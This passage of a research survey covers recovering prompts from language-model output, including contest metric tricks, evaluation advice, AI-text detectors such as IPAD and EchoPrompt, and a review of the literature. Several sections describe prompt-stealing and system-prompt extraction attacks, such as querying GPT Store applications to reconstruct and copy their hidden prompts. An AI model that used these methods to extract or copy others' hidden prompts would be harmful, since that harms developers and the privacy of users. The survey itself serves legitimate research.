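| The same four models, plus the longer fixed sentence | 0.67 |
| Second place | 0.71 |
| First place | about 0.72 |

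The first four scores are from the public leaderboard during the contest, and the others are from the final ranking. Most of the scores come from one competitor's notes, including *Iteration 2. Prompt engineering* (2024) and *Solution Summary*. The winning score is calculated from *Silver Medal in Kaggle Competition*, whose team scored 0.657 and finished 0.059 behind the winners.

The longer fixed sentence began "Please improve this text using the writing style" and then asked for the same meaning in a different tone. It isn't quite grammatical and contains no information about any particular text. Even so, if it did as well on the final texts, a competitor who submitted nothing else could have finished in the top half of 2,175 teams. *Standings LLM Prompt Recovery* (2024), on the programming contest tracker CLIST, lists scores of 0.63 for 468th place and 0.62 for 832nd.

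One team did much better with the same idea. *Prompt Recovery Challenge* describes how the team used a genetic algorithm to repeatedly change a string of words, raising its average similarity to a large set of likely prompts. The team submitted the same string for every text and finished 13th. They had hoped to improve by sorting the texts into 13 groups, each with its own string. Their program chose the right group about 40% of the time, compared with 7% by chance, but sorting would have helped only if it was right about 60% of the time.

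#### Why a generic answer did so well

All the hidden prompts asked for a text to be rewritten, so a general request to rewrite something was fairly close to every one of them. A score of 0.63 corresponds to a cosine of about 0.857. If a correct specific guess has a cosine of 0.94 with the original and a wrong one has 0.80, then with cubing, a competitor making specific guesses has to be right about 37% of the time to beat the fixed sentence. Without cubing, the figure would be about 41%. Cubing therefore made specific guesses slightly more worthwhile, but not enough to make up for how often they were wrong.

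Guesses were often wrong because the task was ambiguous. *Solution Summary* gives an example in which an instruction to use different word choices and an instruction to replace "beautiful" with "cute" could both produce the same sentence. Guessing a specific instruction when the real one was vague lowers the score more than guessing a vague instruction when the real one was specific.

The fixed sentence also benefited from trial and error. About 2,000 people could each make five submissions a day and share what worked, so they were partly fitting the sentence to the leaderboard. That can't fully explain its score, since the much simpler "Improve the text to this." scored 0.60.

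In *Iteration 7. Pause and analysis* (2024), the same competitor estimated the uncertainty of a leaderboard score at about 0.02, which is as large as the difference between the fixed sentence and the four fine-tuned models. When GPT-4 reworded a prompt without changing its meaning, the reworded prompt always scored above 0.70. A program that consistently recovered the right request in its own words should therefore also have scored above 0.70. Even the winning programs scored only slightly above that.

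#### Raising the score without recovering more

Competitors raised their scores by joining several answers together. Sentence-t5-base averages the vectors of all the tokens in a text, so payanotty suggests that joining two answers is roughly like averaging two predictions. *LLM Prompt Recovery 银牌方案总结* (Roschild.Rui, 2024), a summary of a silver-medal entry, describes joining the answers of three models and adding part of the fixed sentence to some of them. Removing final full stops raised the score by about 0.01. An investigator who received one of these joined answers would see several different requests in a row, with no indication of which one to believe.

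The winners also added a string that repeated "lucrarea", a Romanian word for "the work". According to payanotty, this raised scores by up to 0.05. Liu and colleagues explain that sentence-t5-base gives the word almost the same vector as the marker that ends every text. Since that marker contributes to every prompt's vector, adding the word moves any answer's vector closer to any prompt's.

As a simplified example, suppose the original prompt has the vector (1, 2) and a wrong answer has (−1, 2), where the second number represents what all texts have in common. Their cosine similarity is 0.60. Averaging the wrong answer's vector with that of an added string, (0, 3), gives (−0.5, 2.5) and raises the similarity to 0.79, even though the answer is still wrong.

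*Solution Summary* suggests that the organisers should have used perplexity to measure how well a recovered prompt predicts the rewritten text. That would have made the "lucrarea" string useless, but it would have required more computing. It would also reward some gibberish that nobody would type, because, as the "evil twins" showed, such prompts can fit the text.

### Checking a method

Ye, Hu and colleagues called in 2025 for clear ways to evaluate inversion in different contexts. The contest suggests where to start, which is to score a constant answer on the same texts as the method. For news articles, a good constant is "Write a news report about" followed by the headline. If the constant scores $b$ and the method scores $s$, the method's share of the possible improvement is

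$$\frac{s-b}{1-b}$$

For the four fine-tuned models in the contest, this is (0.65 − 0.63)/(1 − 0.63), or about 5%.

Published results can look weaker when compared with the score of a constant answer. Many of the instructions in Liu and colleagues' dataset follow a template, so someone who always answered "Please change the sentence by using a mother's style" would get a ROUGE-L of 8/9 whenever the original named another person's style, and 7/9 when it asked for "a persuasive tone". The best method in their tests averaged 0.80, and much of that score may come from the template. Chen, Xu and colleagues (2024), in *Advancing Prompt Recovery in NLP*, tested several models on the same kind of task with the contest's measure, and the scores ranged from 0.48 to 0.61. Their texts may have differed from the contest's, but a fixed sentence scored 0.63 in the contest, so 0.61 is not good evidence that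 a model recovered anything.

Topic, task and slant need separate scores, because a method can do well on the first two by reading the headline. Suppose a test has 100 articles, 20 from hostile prompts and 80 from neutral ones, and a method reports a hostile prompt for 12 of the 20 and 8 of the 80. It is right about 84 articles, barely better than the 80 it would get right by always answering "neutral". Of the 20 prompts it called hostile, 8 were neutral, which anyone who might accuse a writer on the basis of this method needs to know.

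The test should also include models and kinds of prompt that the method has never seen. *Iteration 7. Pause and analysis* reports a score of 0.81 on validation data made with GPT-4, but scores between 0.51 and 0.63 with various approaches in the contest. Gemma's answers often opened with a line that hinted at the instruction, such as "Here is your shanty". Researchers should delete such lines from the test texts, because they can make the test too easy and a publisher would normally remove them.

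Cosine similarity alone may hide a drop in performance on unfamiliar models. It barely fell when Suhail and colleagues switched from Qwen's answers to Llama 2's, which could mean the method still recovered the meaning or the measure hardly responds to errors. There is some evidence for the first explanation, because a version of their method that barely worked scored 48 on the same measure.

The method should be tested separately on edited text, since few people publish a model's text untouched. Editors could shorten the same articles, add a paragraph or tone down the language, and researchers could then score each version separately. If light editing sharply lowers the slant score, a neutral score on a published article is only weak evidence that the prompt was neutral.

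A method that returns several candidates should give each one a probability, and those probabilities also need testing. A simple way to get them is to sample an inverse model 100 times and count how many of the recovered prompts are hostile. Suhail and colleagues don't test whether prompts that their model produces more often are more likely to be right.

Researchers can check a method's probabilities on articles whose prompts they know. Suppose the method gives each of 40 test articles a 90% probability of having had a hostile prompt, and 26 of them did. That is 65%, so an investigator who gets a 90% result should report something closer to 65%. This correction only holds if hostile prompts are about as common among the investigated articles as they were among the test articles.

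The Brier score summarises this kind of error as the average of $(p-o)^2$, where $p$ is the stated probability and $o$ is 1 if the prompt was hostile and 0 if it wasn't. Lower scores are better. If 20 of 100 prompts are hostile, someone who says "20%" every time scores 0.16, so a method's probabilities are useful only if they score lower than that.

### Checking one recovered prompt

Even a well-tested method can be wrong about the article in hand. The investigator should write down the main rival explanations before running anything, then run every candidate the same number of times on the same model. Suppose 20 runs of each candidate for the strike article give these average similarities to the published version:

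| Candidate | Average similarity |
|---|---|
| Write a news report that makes the union look violent | 0.74 |
| Write a news report on the strike | 0.70 |
| Rewrite the port company's press release | 0.74 |

If the similarities for each prompt have a standard deviation of 0.05, the standard error of the difference between two averages is $0.05\sqrt{2/20}$, or about 0.016. The slanted request's average is 0.04 higher than the neutral one's, or 2.5 standard errors, which is reasonable evidence against the neutral request. The test can't distinguish the slanted request from the press release. The investigator should also compare how the new articles describe the strikers, because that is the part that matters and a general similarity score may miss it.

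Comparing the 20 new articles with one another also helps. If articles from the slanted request average about 0.74 similarity to each other, the published one could easily have come from the same request. If they average 0.85, the published article is unusual, perhaps because the prompt contained something else, an editor changed the text or a different model wrote it.

Someone with the right forward model can also compute the probability of the article given each candidate prompt, which uses more of the evidence than a similarity score does. If the press release still fits as well as the slanted request, the investigator should report both.

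## Using recovered prompts to detect AI text

Several detectors use recovered prompts to find out whether a model wrote an article, whereas the checks on a recovered prompt assume that one did. Detection is difficult because an inverse model returns a plausible prompt for any text, including text that a person wrote.

### Plausible prompts for human writing

Instruction backtranslation creates training data by having a model write an instruction for an existing document, even if the document never had one. *Bootstrap Your Own Context Length* (2024) includes a template for prompting a model to "reverse engineer the writing instruction" behind a document. The template describes the document as a professional writer's response to a hidden instruction and offers the model $1,000,000 for a good answer. The model must respond with only an instruction, so it can't reply that there wasn't one.

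Chen and colleagues print several examples from IPAD, their prompt-based detector. One text appears to be a genuine news report about doping in Russian Paralympic sport from July 2016, six years before ChatGPT was released. IPAD's inverse model returned a request to explain what the International Paralympic Committee had done and why, which describes the report fairly well. Another text looks like a real customer's restaurant review. The prompt recovered from it mentions a wide selection of bagels and a front patio, neither of which is in the review.

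A recovered prompt can be partly right even when a human wrote the text. Students usually write essays in answer to a set question, so Chen and colleagues compared the recovered prompts with those questions. The average cosine similarity was 0.69 for machine-written essays and 0.57 for students' own. A recovered prompt that matches the assignment may therefore only mean that the student answered the question.

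Bayes' rule shows what is missing. Let $M$ mean that a machine wrote the text $y$ and $H$ that a person did:

$$\frac{P(M \mid y)}{P(H \mid y)} = \frac{\sum_x p(y \mid x)\,p(x)}{p_H(y)} \times \frac{P(M)}{P(H)}$$

The sum covers every possible prompt $x$, and $p_H(y)$ is the probability that a person would write this text. An inverse model looks for a prompt that contributes a lot to the sum, but it doesn't estimate $p_H(y)$. If the sum is $e^{-400}$ and $p_H(y)$ is $e^{-395}$, a person is about 150 times more likely than the model to write the text, even if the best prompt looks sensible. Nobody can calculate $p_H(y)$ directly, so a detector needs some other way to compare the text with human writing.

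### DPIC, the earlier version of the idea

Yu, Qi and colleagues (2023), in *DPIC*, start from the observation that a machine-written text reflects both its prompt and the habits of the model that wrote it. If a detector could compare the text with another machine-written text on the same prompt, the remaining differences should come mostly from the writer. Their method has four steps:

1. Ask a language model for a question that the text would answer.
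2. Have the same model answer that question.
3. Use an encoder to turn the original text and the new answer into 4,096 numbers each.
4. Give both lists to a small trained classifier, which decides whether a machine wrote the original.

The classifier learned from human and machine answers to the same questions. The researchers then tested it on news, stories and biomedical answers. These are the average AUROCs as percentages:

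| Writer of the machine texts | DPIC | Fast-DetectGPT |
|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT | 96.3 | 96.2 |
| GPT-4 | 97.3 | 90.6 |
| Claude 3 Opus | 98.8 | 95.9 |

Yu and colleagues tested whether the recovered prompt itself helps detection. They cut each text in half, had a model continue from the first half, and trained a classifier to compare the continuation with the original. On biomedical answers by GPT-4, giving the model the recovered prompt as well raised the AUROC from 76.7 to 82.2.

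A recovered prompt doesn't have to be correct to help with detection. For texts by GPT-4 and Claude 3, regenerating from the recovered prompt gave a closer match than using the original one. Yu and colleagues suggest that users' prompts often lack detail, while a prompt recovered from the text includes some of its content. A recovered prompt that contains details the model made up could therefore work better in a detector than the real one. For the report on Paralympic doping, the prompt DPIC recovered covered only the key findings of an investigator's report, a small part of the story.

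It is also unclear how much DPIC relies on comparing the two texts. The classifier receives the full list of numbers for the original text, so it could partly be judging that text alone, as an ordinary classifier does. When it received only the differences between the two lists, its AUROC on ChatGPT's stories fell from 98.2 to 89.8. Yu and colleagues attribute the drop to lost information about the writer's habits, but some of that information may not depend on the regenerated text.

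### IPAD

IPAD, which Chen and colleagues presented at the NeurIPS conference in 2025, has a trained inverse model and two separate checks. The inverse model and both checking models are versions of Phi-3 Medium, an open Microsoft model, fine-tuned with LoRA. The system works in five steps:

1. The inverse model reads the text $T$ and writes a predicted prompt $P$.
2. The first checking model reads $P$ and $T$ and judges whether a language model could have written $T$ from $P$.
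3. GPT-3.5 Turbo writes a new text, $T'$, from the predicted prompt.
4. The second checking model reads $T'$ and $T$. Its instructions identify $T'$ as machine-written and ask whether a language model also wrote $T$ from a similar prompt.
5. The program converts the two yes-or-no answers into probabilities and combines them.

The combined probability is

$$\hat p = w\,p_{\text{prompt}} + (1-w)\,p_{\text{text}}$$

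where $p_{\text{prompt}}$ comes from the first check, $p_{\text{text}}$ comes from the second, and $w$ sets their relative weight. IPAD labels the text as machine-written if $\hat p$ is above a threshold. Suppose the first check gives 0.9 and the second gives 0.4. With equal weights, the result is 0.65, so a threshold of 0.5 would flag the text even though the comparison with the regenerated text pointed towards a human writer.

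#### Training data

Of the inverse model's 45,400 training pairs, 30,000 came from a large general collection and 1,000 from two smaller ones. The other 14,400 came from OUTFOX, a collection of essay questions with essays written by students and by language models.

Chen and colleagues trained the checking models only on OUTFOX. They took 14,400 student essays and 14,400 machine-written ones, recovered a prompt for each and had GPT-3.5 Turbo write a new essay from it. The training data therefore paired human writing with plausible prompts, and the correct answer for those pairs was "no". This is how IPAD deals with the missing $p_H(y)$, although its examples of human writing were all student essays.

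#### Results

On familiar essays, IPAD's average recall was 9.05 points higher than the best rival's. Average recall is the mean of the share of human texts correctly identified and the share of machine texts correctly identified. On unfamiliar texts from DetectRL, a benchmark of scientific abstracts, news, stories and reviews, IPAD's AUROC was 12.93 points higher than the best rival's, and 5.48 points higher when the texts had been altered to evade detection.

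The size of the lead depends partly on how well the researchers set up the rival detectors. An earlier version of the IPAD paper reports an average AUROC of 48 for Fast-DetectGPT on DetectRL's unaltered texts, slightly worse than guessing. Bao and colleagues later measured 91 for the same detector on texts from the same benchmark, using Llama 3 8B to calculate the probabilities. The tests used different samples, but that is unlikely to explain such a large gap.

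IPAD also caught an average of 95.3% of the machine-written texts in three structured datasets, compared with 85.4% for Binoculars. This comparison omits false positives, so a detector that flagged every text would have scored 100%.

Paraphrasing affected the two checks very differently. Chen and colleagues tested them on news articles by ChatGPT, GPT-4 and Claude 3, before and after rewriting by DIPPER, a model built to paraphrase. These are average AUROCs across the three writers:

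| Detector | Original articles | Paraphrased articles |
|---|---|---|
| IPAD, prompt against text | 99.5 | 90.3 |
| IPAD, regenerated text against text | 99.3 | 98.3 |
| DPIC | 100.0 | 100.0 |

The regenerated text clearly made the system more robust. The comparison with DPIC is less reliable because Chen and colleagues had no access to DPIC's code. They copied its scores from the DPIC paper and tested IPAD on 200 texts per dataset that they had assembled to match. There is no evidence here that IPAD's trained inverse model handles paraphrasing better than DPIC's simple request for a question.

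#### Testing the parts separately

Chen and colleagues also trained versions of the detector that received only the text or only the predicted prompt, and both did poorly. The predicted prompts do differ slightly between human and machine texts. Second-person pronouns such as "you" appeared 75 times per 1,000 prompts predicted from human texts, but only twice per 1,000 from machine texts. Most prompts from human texts still had no such pronoun, so a detector using only this clue would miss nearly all human texts.

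These results support combining a text with its recovered prompt or with a regenerated text. They don't show that the recovered prompt has to be accurate. To test that, researchers could replace the prompt with the article's headline or with a prompt recovered from another article on the same subject. If detection barely changed, the prompt would only need to indicate the general topic.

*Robust LLM-Generated Text Detection through Matched Conditional-Response Probing* (Hao, Wang and colleagues, 2026) builds a comparison of this kind into the detector. A language model writes a short description of the text, then measures how predictable the text is with that description, with a different one and with none. A trained classifier uses the differences between these measurements to judge whether a person or an AI wrote the text. The description only needs to match the text in meaning, so this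 method isn't designed to recover what a user typed either.

### EchoPrompt

Bao and colleagues dispense with the specific prompt entirely. Their detector, EchoPrompt, puts the same short preamble before every text. The preamble addresses the model as a helpful assistant and continues, "Below is the content you generated in response to a user's request". EchoPrompt then measures how much more probable the text is to an instruction-tuned model that has read the preamble than to the corresponding base model, which hasn't:

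$$\text{score} = \frac{1}{n-1}\sum_{t=2}^{n}\left[\log P_{\text{inst}}(y_t \mid c, y_1,\dots,y_{t-1}) - \log P_{\text{base}}(y_t \mid y_1,\dots,y_{t-1})\right]$$

Here $y_1,\dots,y_n$ are the tokens of the text and $c$ is the preamble. If a token has a probability of 12% under the instruction-tuned model and 10% under the base model, it adds $\log 1.2$, or 0.18, to the sum. Common words are easy for both models to predict, so subtracting the base model's log-probability removes much of their effect. A higher average means the text is more likely to be machine-written.

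To isolate the preamble's effect, Bao and colleagues ran single models over the same texts with and without it. With the base version of Llama 3.2 3B, the preamble raised the log-probability of machine text by an average of 0.0385 nats per token and lowered that of human text by 0.0381. Over a 200-token article, the difference between these small shifts adds up to about 15 nats. The reference to a user's request contributed more than the statement that the model is an assistant.

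EchoPrompt averaged an AUROC of 95.56 across five test sets, slightly above the 94.87 of IRM, the next-best detector. Its lead was clearer at a 1% false positive rate, where it caught 81.86% of machine texts and IRM caught 73.11%. However, EchoPrompt caught only about 70% on two of the five sets.

Those results used Llama 3 8B. With some other pairs of models, EchoPrompt fell behind simpler or older methods:

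| Models used for scoring | EchoPrompt, average AUROC | Best rival, average AUROC |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 8B | 95.6 | 94.9 |
| Llama 3.2 1B | 93.4 | 93.6 |
| Falcon 7B | 86.9 | 89.4 |
| Qwen2.5 3B | 71.7 | 76.5 |

Performance also depends on the length of the text and the model that wrote it. The AUROC averaged 75.8 on texts of up to 40 words and 98.9 on texts of 321 to 360 words. It was 82.5 on texts by a group of older or non-chat models such as GPT-2, which fits the explanation that EchoPrompt detects the effects of training a model to respond to requests.

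Bao and colleagues tested whether EchoPrompt flags people who happen to write like a chatbot, using human and ChatGPT answers to the same questions. The average AUROC was 98.7. The answers came from HC3, the collection they had also used to choose the preamble, so a test on an unrelated collection would be more convincing.

EchoPrompt does not recover the specific instruction, so a high score for the strike article would suggest that a chatbot wrote it but would not show what the user asked for.

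### The predicted prompt as an explanation

IPAD gives its user a predicted prompt as well as a verdict. Chen and colleagues argue that this makes the verdict easier to trust and check. For example, a student accused of using AI could point out that the predicted prompt is about bagels, which the text never mentions, but would have nothing specific to dispute if given only a score.

Other researchers also want detectors to give reasons. *Why AI-Generated Text Detection Fails* (2026) argues that schools need evidence for a verdict that may affect a student's grade. *Show, Don't TELL* (2026) presents a detector that gives specific evidence with each verdict, partly so that users can learn to recognise machine writing themselves.

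In IPAD's user study, ten people examined the system's output for two texts and rated it from 1 to 5. It averaged 4.1 for trust. All ten gave it a 5 for debugging, because they could follow the process through the predicted prompt and the regenerated text. Some worried about the energy needed to run three language models for each verdict.

The ratings don't show whether the participants could tell a correct verdict from a wrong one, because people can like an explanation that misleads them. *An Evaluation of Explanation Methods for Black-Box Detectors of Machine-Generated Text* (2024) tested this by asking people to predict what a detector would decide. They rated the explanations from a method called LIME as the most useful, but those explanations made their predictions worse.

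The predicted prompt has one advantage over an explanation that a program writes afterwards, because IPAD uses the prompt to reach its verdict. An explanation written afterwards has to be checked separately against the evidence the detector used. For *NotAI.AI* (2026), two language models did this for 500 explanations. The paper notes that this check measures fidelity to the detector's evidence, not whether the verdict is correct. Likewise, IPAD can wrongly label a text as AI-generated even though it used the predicted prompt to reach that verdict.

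Chen and colleagues' own results suggest that a user would struggle to check the verdict from what IPAD displays. They tried replacing the trained checks with simpler ones:

| Method of deciding | Human texts correct | Machine texts correct |
|---|---|---|
| Cosine similarity with a fixed threshold | 61.2% | 95.2% |
| Asking ChatGPT | 33.2% | 64.5% |
| IPAD's trained checks | 98.5% | 100% |

A simple similarity test wrongly flagged 38.8% of the human texts, and ChatGPT did slightly worse overall than guessing. The trained checks must therefore rely on patterns that general similarity doesn't reveal. A person who sees two essays making the same points may conclude that a machine wrote both, when the essays are similar because they answer the same question. People who often use chatbots might do better, since they are good at recognising machine text, but the IPAD study didn't test that.

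The predicted prompt also isn't independent of the verdict. IPAD derives the prompt from the same text and uses it to calculate the score, so treating the two as separate pieces of evidence counts the same evidence twice. In a misconduct case, the evidence is the detector's result together with its error rate on similar texts. The predicted prompt is an illustration, and whoever presents it should say that IPAD would also have produced one for a human text.

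A better user study would show people predicted prompts and regenerated texts for both human and machine writing, include some wrong verdicts, and measure whether people's decisions improved. An investigator can try a small version of this with the strike article by running IPAD on several reports about the strike that journalists are known to have written themselves. If the predicted prompts and regenerated texts for those reports look just as convincing, the ones for the suspicious article shouldn't count against its author.

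## Why the task has received little study

Researchers had recovered open-ended prompts from text before June 2024, mostly to find out whether someone could steal them. That month, Give and colleagues in Oslo called prompt recovery "an underexplored area" and, despite this earlier work, described their study as the first investigation "without a closed set of tasks". Their purpose was new, though. They wanted to learn what the people behind generated texts intend, which few researchers have pursued since.

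### Whether the Oslo study was the first

Give and colleagues compared their work with AutoPrompt and similar systems, which look for the best prompt for set tasks such as translation or sentiment analysis. Their study was new by that comparison because it covered creative writing and general questions. But they cited none of the earlier papers on recovering hidden prompts from a language model's output.

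In November 2023, Morris and colleagues included a text-only model as a baseline for their probability-based method. They drew their prompts from a collection of 2.33 million that included Dolly, the source of the Oslo prompts. *Prompt Stealing Attacks Against Large Language Models* (Sha and Zhang, February 2024) describes a system that reconstructs prompts from generated answers. A classifier predicts whether the prompt gave the model a role or worked examples. ChatGPT then guesses the prompt from the answer, and the system adds a role or examples if the classifier predicted them. *PRSA*, from the same month, presents a method that needs only one or a few examples of an application's inputs and outputs.

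Two more papers followed in May 2024: output2prompt, by Zhang and colleagues, and DORY, by Gao and colleagues. The DORY paper already used the name "prompt recovery", and its test prompts included requests for poems and essays. Gao and colleagues also ran much the same text-only experiment as the Oslo researchers, as a comparison for their own method. When asked for "a likely original prompt", GPT-3.5 had a ROUGE-L score of 0.29 on general instructions without examples and 0.48 with five. The Oslo study, which used a different model and different prompts, found a similar improvement from adding examples.

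The Oslo researchers could easily have missed papers that came out a few weeks before theirs, but missing the ones from November and February is harder to excuse.

Give and colleagues' purpose is more plausibly new. They studied the problem mainly to understand the intentions of people who generate texts. Gao and colleagues had suggested that prompt recovery could help clarify who is responsible for harmful content, but they mentioned this alongside several other uses and also described recovery as a common attack.

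### The field from 2023 to 2026

Suhail and colleagues trace neural network inversion, working back from a network's output to an input, to at least 1990. In 2014 and 2015, security researchers turned it into an attack on private data, and others later used it to reconstruct faces from face-recognition systems. When Morris and colleagues applied inversion to prompts, they followed the security researchers in starting with a threat model, a description of what an attacker can see and wants to get.

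These are the main papers on recovering prompts from a model's output:

| Date | Work | Name for the task | Evidence used | Main aim |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| November 2023 | Morris and colleagues | Language model inversion | Probabilities | Reveal hidden prompts in online services |
| February 2024 | Sha and Zhang | Prompt stealing | Answers | Warn that prompts can be stolen |
| February 2024 | *PRSA* | Prompt stealing | A few inputs and outputs | Copy what a prompt does |
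| May 2024 | Gao and colleagues | Prompt recovery | Text and its probabilities | Address privacy, copyright and responsibility |
| May 2024 | Zhang and colleagues | Prompt extraction | Up to 64 texts | Copy applications |
| June 2024 | Give and colleagues | Prompt recovery | One text | Understand intentions |
| November 2024 | Li and Klabjan | Reverse prompt engineering | Five texts | Reuse good prompts |
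| June 2025 | Nazir and colleagues | Prompt inversion | Probabilities | Reveal hidden system prompts |
| July 2025 | Skapars and colleagues | Language model inversion | Logits or text | Recover exact inputs |
| November 2025 | Ye, Hu and colleagues | Language model inversion | One or several texts | Test attacks on hidden prompts |
| July 2026 | Suhail and colleagues | LLM inversion | One text | Recover wording, block harmful prompts |

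Prompt recovery has improved. In 2023 the text-only baseline recovered no prompts exactly, while the newest method recovers many short ones from a single answer if it was trained on the model that wrote the answer. Skapars and colleagues still write that no existing method can reliably recover an input from text or logits alone, which is fair for longer prompts and for models the method wasn't trained on.

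The task was therefore "underexplored" in 2024, when there were only a handful of papers on it. Researchers have since studied the recovery of short chatbot prompts more widely, but recovering prompts for the Oslo researchers' purpose is still underexplored.

### One task under many names

Papers on this task use different names, which makes them easy to miss. A search of paper titles for "prompt recovery" in June 2024 would have found DORY but not output2prompt or the papers by Morris and by Sha and Zhang. Suhail and colleagues' review of earlier work discusses seven papers on inverting language models, but still omits DORY, the Oslo study and Sha and Zhang's attack. Detection researchers have added another name, "inverse prompt", for the prompts that IPAD predicts.

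The names for these attacks also overlap in confusing ways. *Prompt Inference Attack on Distributed Large Language Model Inference Frameworks* (2025) uses "prompt inversion" for recovering text from embeddings and lists "LLM output inversion" as a different attack. *A Survey on Model Extraction Attacks and Defenses for Large Language Models* (2025) separates prompt stealing, which takes valuable prompts such as system prompts, from prompt reconstruction, which recovers instruction patterns and examples from outputs. Yet Sha and Zhang's prompt-stealing attack works from outputs and has a component called the "prompt reconstructor".

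A reader who wants to follow the field has to search for all of these terms. It also helps to check what evidence each method uses, since this is rarely clear from the name.

### How security goals shaped the research

Most of these researchers wanted to know whether an outsider could obtain a prompt someone was trying to keep secret. Prompts can be worth money, and the survey of model extraction calls stealing them "an economic threat rather than merely a technical vulnerability". *Stealing Secret Prompts With 3× Accuracy*, a web page about Nazir and colleagues' method, describes a "cottage industry" of people trying to work out the hidden system prompts of AI services.

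Researchers' aims affected what they counted as success. Zhang and colleagues wanted to show that someone could copy a chatbot from the GPT Store, OpenAI's marketplace for customised versions of ChatGPT. They call recovering the exact prompt "overkill" for this purpose, because a prompt with a similar meaning produces a similar chatbot. That standard is reasonable for copying a chatbot, but not for investigating what someone intended.

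*PRSA* uses language similar to the Oslo researchers', since its method infers the "intent" behind a prompt. But "intent" here means what the prompt tells the model to do, not why a person wanted the result. The method infers it in order to write a substitute prompt that does the same job.

Security goals also affected the text that researchers gave their methods. To recover system prompts, Zhang and colleagues sent each application four requests, one of which asked it to describe itself in 16 short sentences. Such descriptions reveal a lot about the system prompt, but few published articles contain them.

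They also ruled out help from another language model, because an attack that depends on one could fail if its developer changed the model or made it refuse. An investigator has no such reason to avoid such help, but under these rules, asking a general-purpose model for the prompt could only be a baseline.

Some of the security scenarios resemble an investigation. Zhang and colleagues' threat model includes an attacker who wants the prompts behind texts that other people have published, but in the main test their method received 64 answers to each prompt. Ye, Hu and colleagues test recovery from a single output, but they imagine several computers sharing the work of running a model, with a malicious user at the last one who sees the answer. Neither paper tests its method on a published article.

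### How much larger detection is

No one has counted the studies in both fields by the same method, so only a rough comparison is possible. *Human or Machine?* (Ahmad, Torres-Ruiz and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 44 empirical studies of detection, 30 collections of test data with more than 4 million texts in total, and six major shared tasks, which are public competitions where many teams work on the same problem. Kirichenko's review covered 73 papers. Reviews include only some of the studies in a field, so the full number is certainly higher.

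Suhail and colleagues discuss seven papers on prompt recovery, and adding the ones they leave out brings the total to about twenty. This count is generous because it includes methods that need probabilities, hidden states or the source of a rewritten text. Fewer than ten of the papers try to recover a prompt from one finished text alone. The only large public competition, the Kaggle contest, supplied the source texts.

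Research on detection also began earlier. *Reviewing the performance of AI detection tools* covers 17 articles from January to November 2023 that tested how well detectors work. Morris and colleagues did not publish the first paper on language model inversion until November 2023. By March 2025, the detection literature was the subject of a 64-page review, *A Survey on LLM-Generated Text Detection* (Wu, Yang and colleagues, 2025), which still called for more research on detectors.

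### Possible reasons for the gap

The best-supported explanation is that more people need to detect AI-generated text than to recover its prompt. Schools want to know whether students wrote their own essays, and the 2023 review lists "higher education" among its keywords. Academic publishers have a similar need. *Rising Prevalence of Detected AI-Generated Text in Medical Literature* (Wolfrath, Patel and colleagues, 2026) notes that many publishers now require authors to disclose AI use, and compares those disclosures with the results of commercial detection software.

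Demand for detection is likely to grow with the amount of machine text. In *SnapJudge* (2026), a detector tested on papers from arXiv, a public research repository, flagged 17.6% of mathematical proofs from August 2026, compared with 0.008% of proofs from three years before ChatGPT. A yes-or-no answer is enough to enforce a disclosure rule, so customers who want to enforce one have little reason to pay for a recovered prompt. This evidence is circumstantial, since none of these papers includes researchers' accounts of how they chose their topics. But demand also explains why prompt recovery grew fastest where prompts have commercial value.

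A second plausible cause is that AI-generated texts found in circulation rarely come with their prompts. This explains why so few researchers have tested prompt-recovery methods on real propaganda. Of the campaign articles that Icard and colleagues collected, only one contained a nearly complete set of instructions. The missing prompts can't explain a lack of methods, though, because researchers can easily make training pairs by giving known prompts to a model.

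Recovery is harder because many prompts can fit the same text, as Suhail and colleagues acknowledge in the first lines of their paper. People have still worked on the task, because security researchers can often use any prompt that has the same effect. The ambiguity is mainly a problem for those who want to know what a particular person asked for, so it probably steered researchers towards other goals more than it discouraged them from studying the task.

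Published texts also come from many models, and people often edit them. Detection has the same problem, and *On the Detectability of LLM-Generated Text* (2025) points out that people also use models to paraphrase and translate, while detectors mostly learn from the output of the most common and direct prompts. Researchers kept building detectors anyway, so this difficulty can't be the main reason they neglected recovery. The variety of models may not be the hardest part. When Suhail and colleagues applied their Qwen-trained model to answers by GPT-4o, the recovered prompts had a BERTScore of 82, about the same as for Qwen's own answers, although they matched the original wording much less closely. Editing is a more serious obstacle because hardly anyone has measured its effect on recovery.

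AI companies have the most data, but they can often look up a prompt in their records, so they have little reason to infer it. Morris and colleagues write at the start of their paper that "in most contexts, this question is pointless", since whoever runs the model already has the prompt. This may explain a lack of interest inside those companies, but not among university researchers, who have no access to the records.

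There is little sign that fear of misuse has discouraged research. Skapars and colleagues demonstrated the privacy risk by recovering 139 tokens of personal information from invented chatbot conversations. They still released their code, as did Morris and colleagues and Zhang and colleagues. Sha and Zhang treated the danger as a reason to publish, and urged other researchers to develop defences. Some people may have decided not to publish, but the literature would not show this.

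### What the available data lack

Researchers have large collections of prompts, but most of the twelve that Morris and colleagues combined were not records of people using a chatbot for their own purposes. Employees wrote the Dolly prompts for a training set, a language model wrote those in Unnatural Instructions, and another collection consists of prompts for generating images.

Two of the twelve collections are closer to ordinary use because they contain real requests from many people. One is ShareGPT, with about 54,000 prompts, and the other comes from Chatbot Arena, a site for comparing chatbots. But ShareGPT contains only what users chose to share, and someone running a covert campaign would be unlikely to post their prompts there. People on Chatbot Arena were often just trying out the models.

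Neither collection records what the user did with the answer, such as editing or publishing it. A researcher could use them to test whether a method recovers a request, but not whether it identifies the user's purpose.

System prompts are even scarcer. Zhang and colleagues knew of no large, representative public collection, so they gathered the names and descriptions of 26,000 GPT Store applications and had GPT-3.5 write a system prompt for each. They had only 79 real system prompts in English, so most of their results for system prompts are based on ones that GPT-3.5 wrote.

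Icard and colleagues' collection has the opposite gap. Its articles are public and their use in a deceptive campaign is well documented, but the prompts are missing apart from the leaks. The websites have since shut down, so nobody can collect more from them.

### The part that remains little studied

Nobody has yet shown that a method can recover the purpose of a single published text by an unknown model. Several studies cover part of this problem:

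| Study | Needs only one text | Handles an unknown model | Uses published texts | Checks the purpose |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Give and colleagues | Yes | No | No | No |
| Suhail and colleagues | Yes | Partly | No | No |
| Amram | No | No | No | Yes |
| Icard and colleagues | No | Yes | Yes | Only through leaks |

Suhail and colleagues' work is marked "partly" because they tested their method on answers from models it hadn't trained on, but only with short chatbot prompts. Amram's method identified purposes, but only by choosing from a list.

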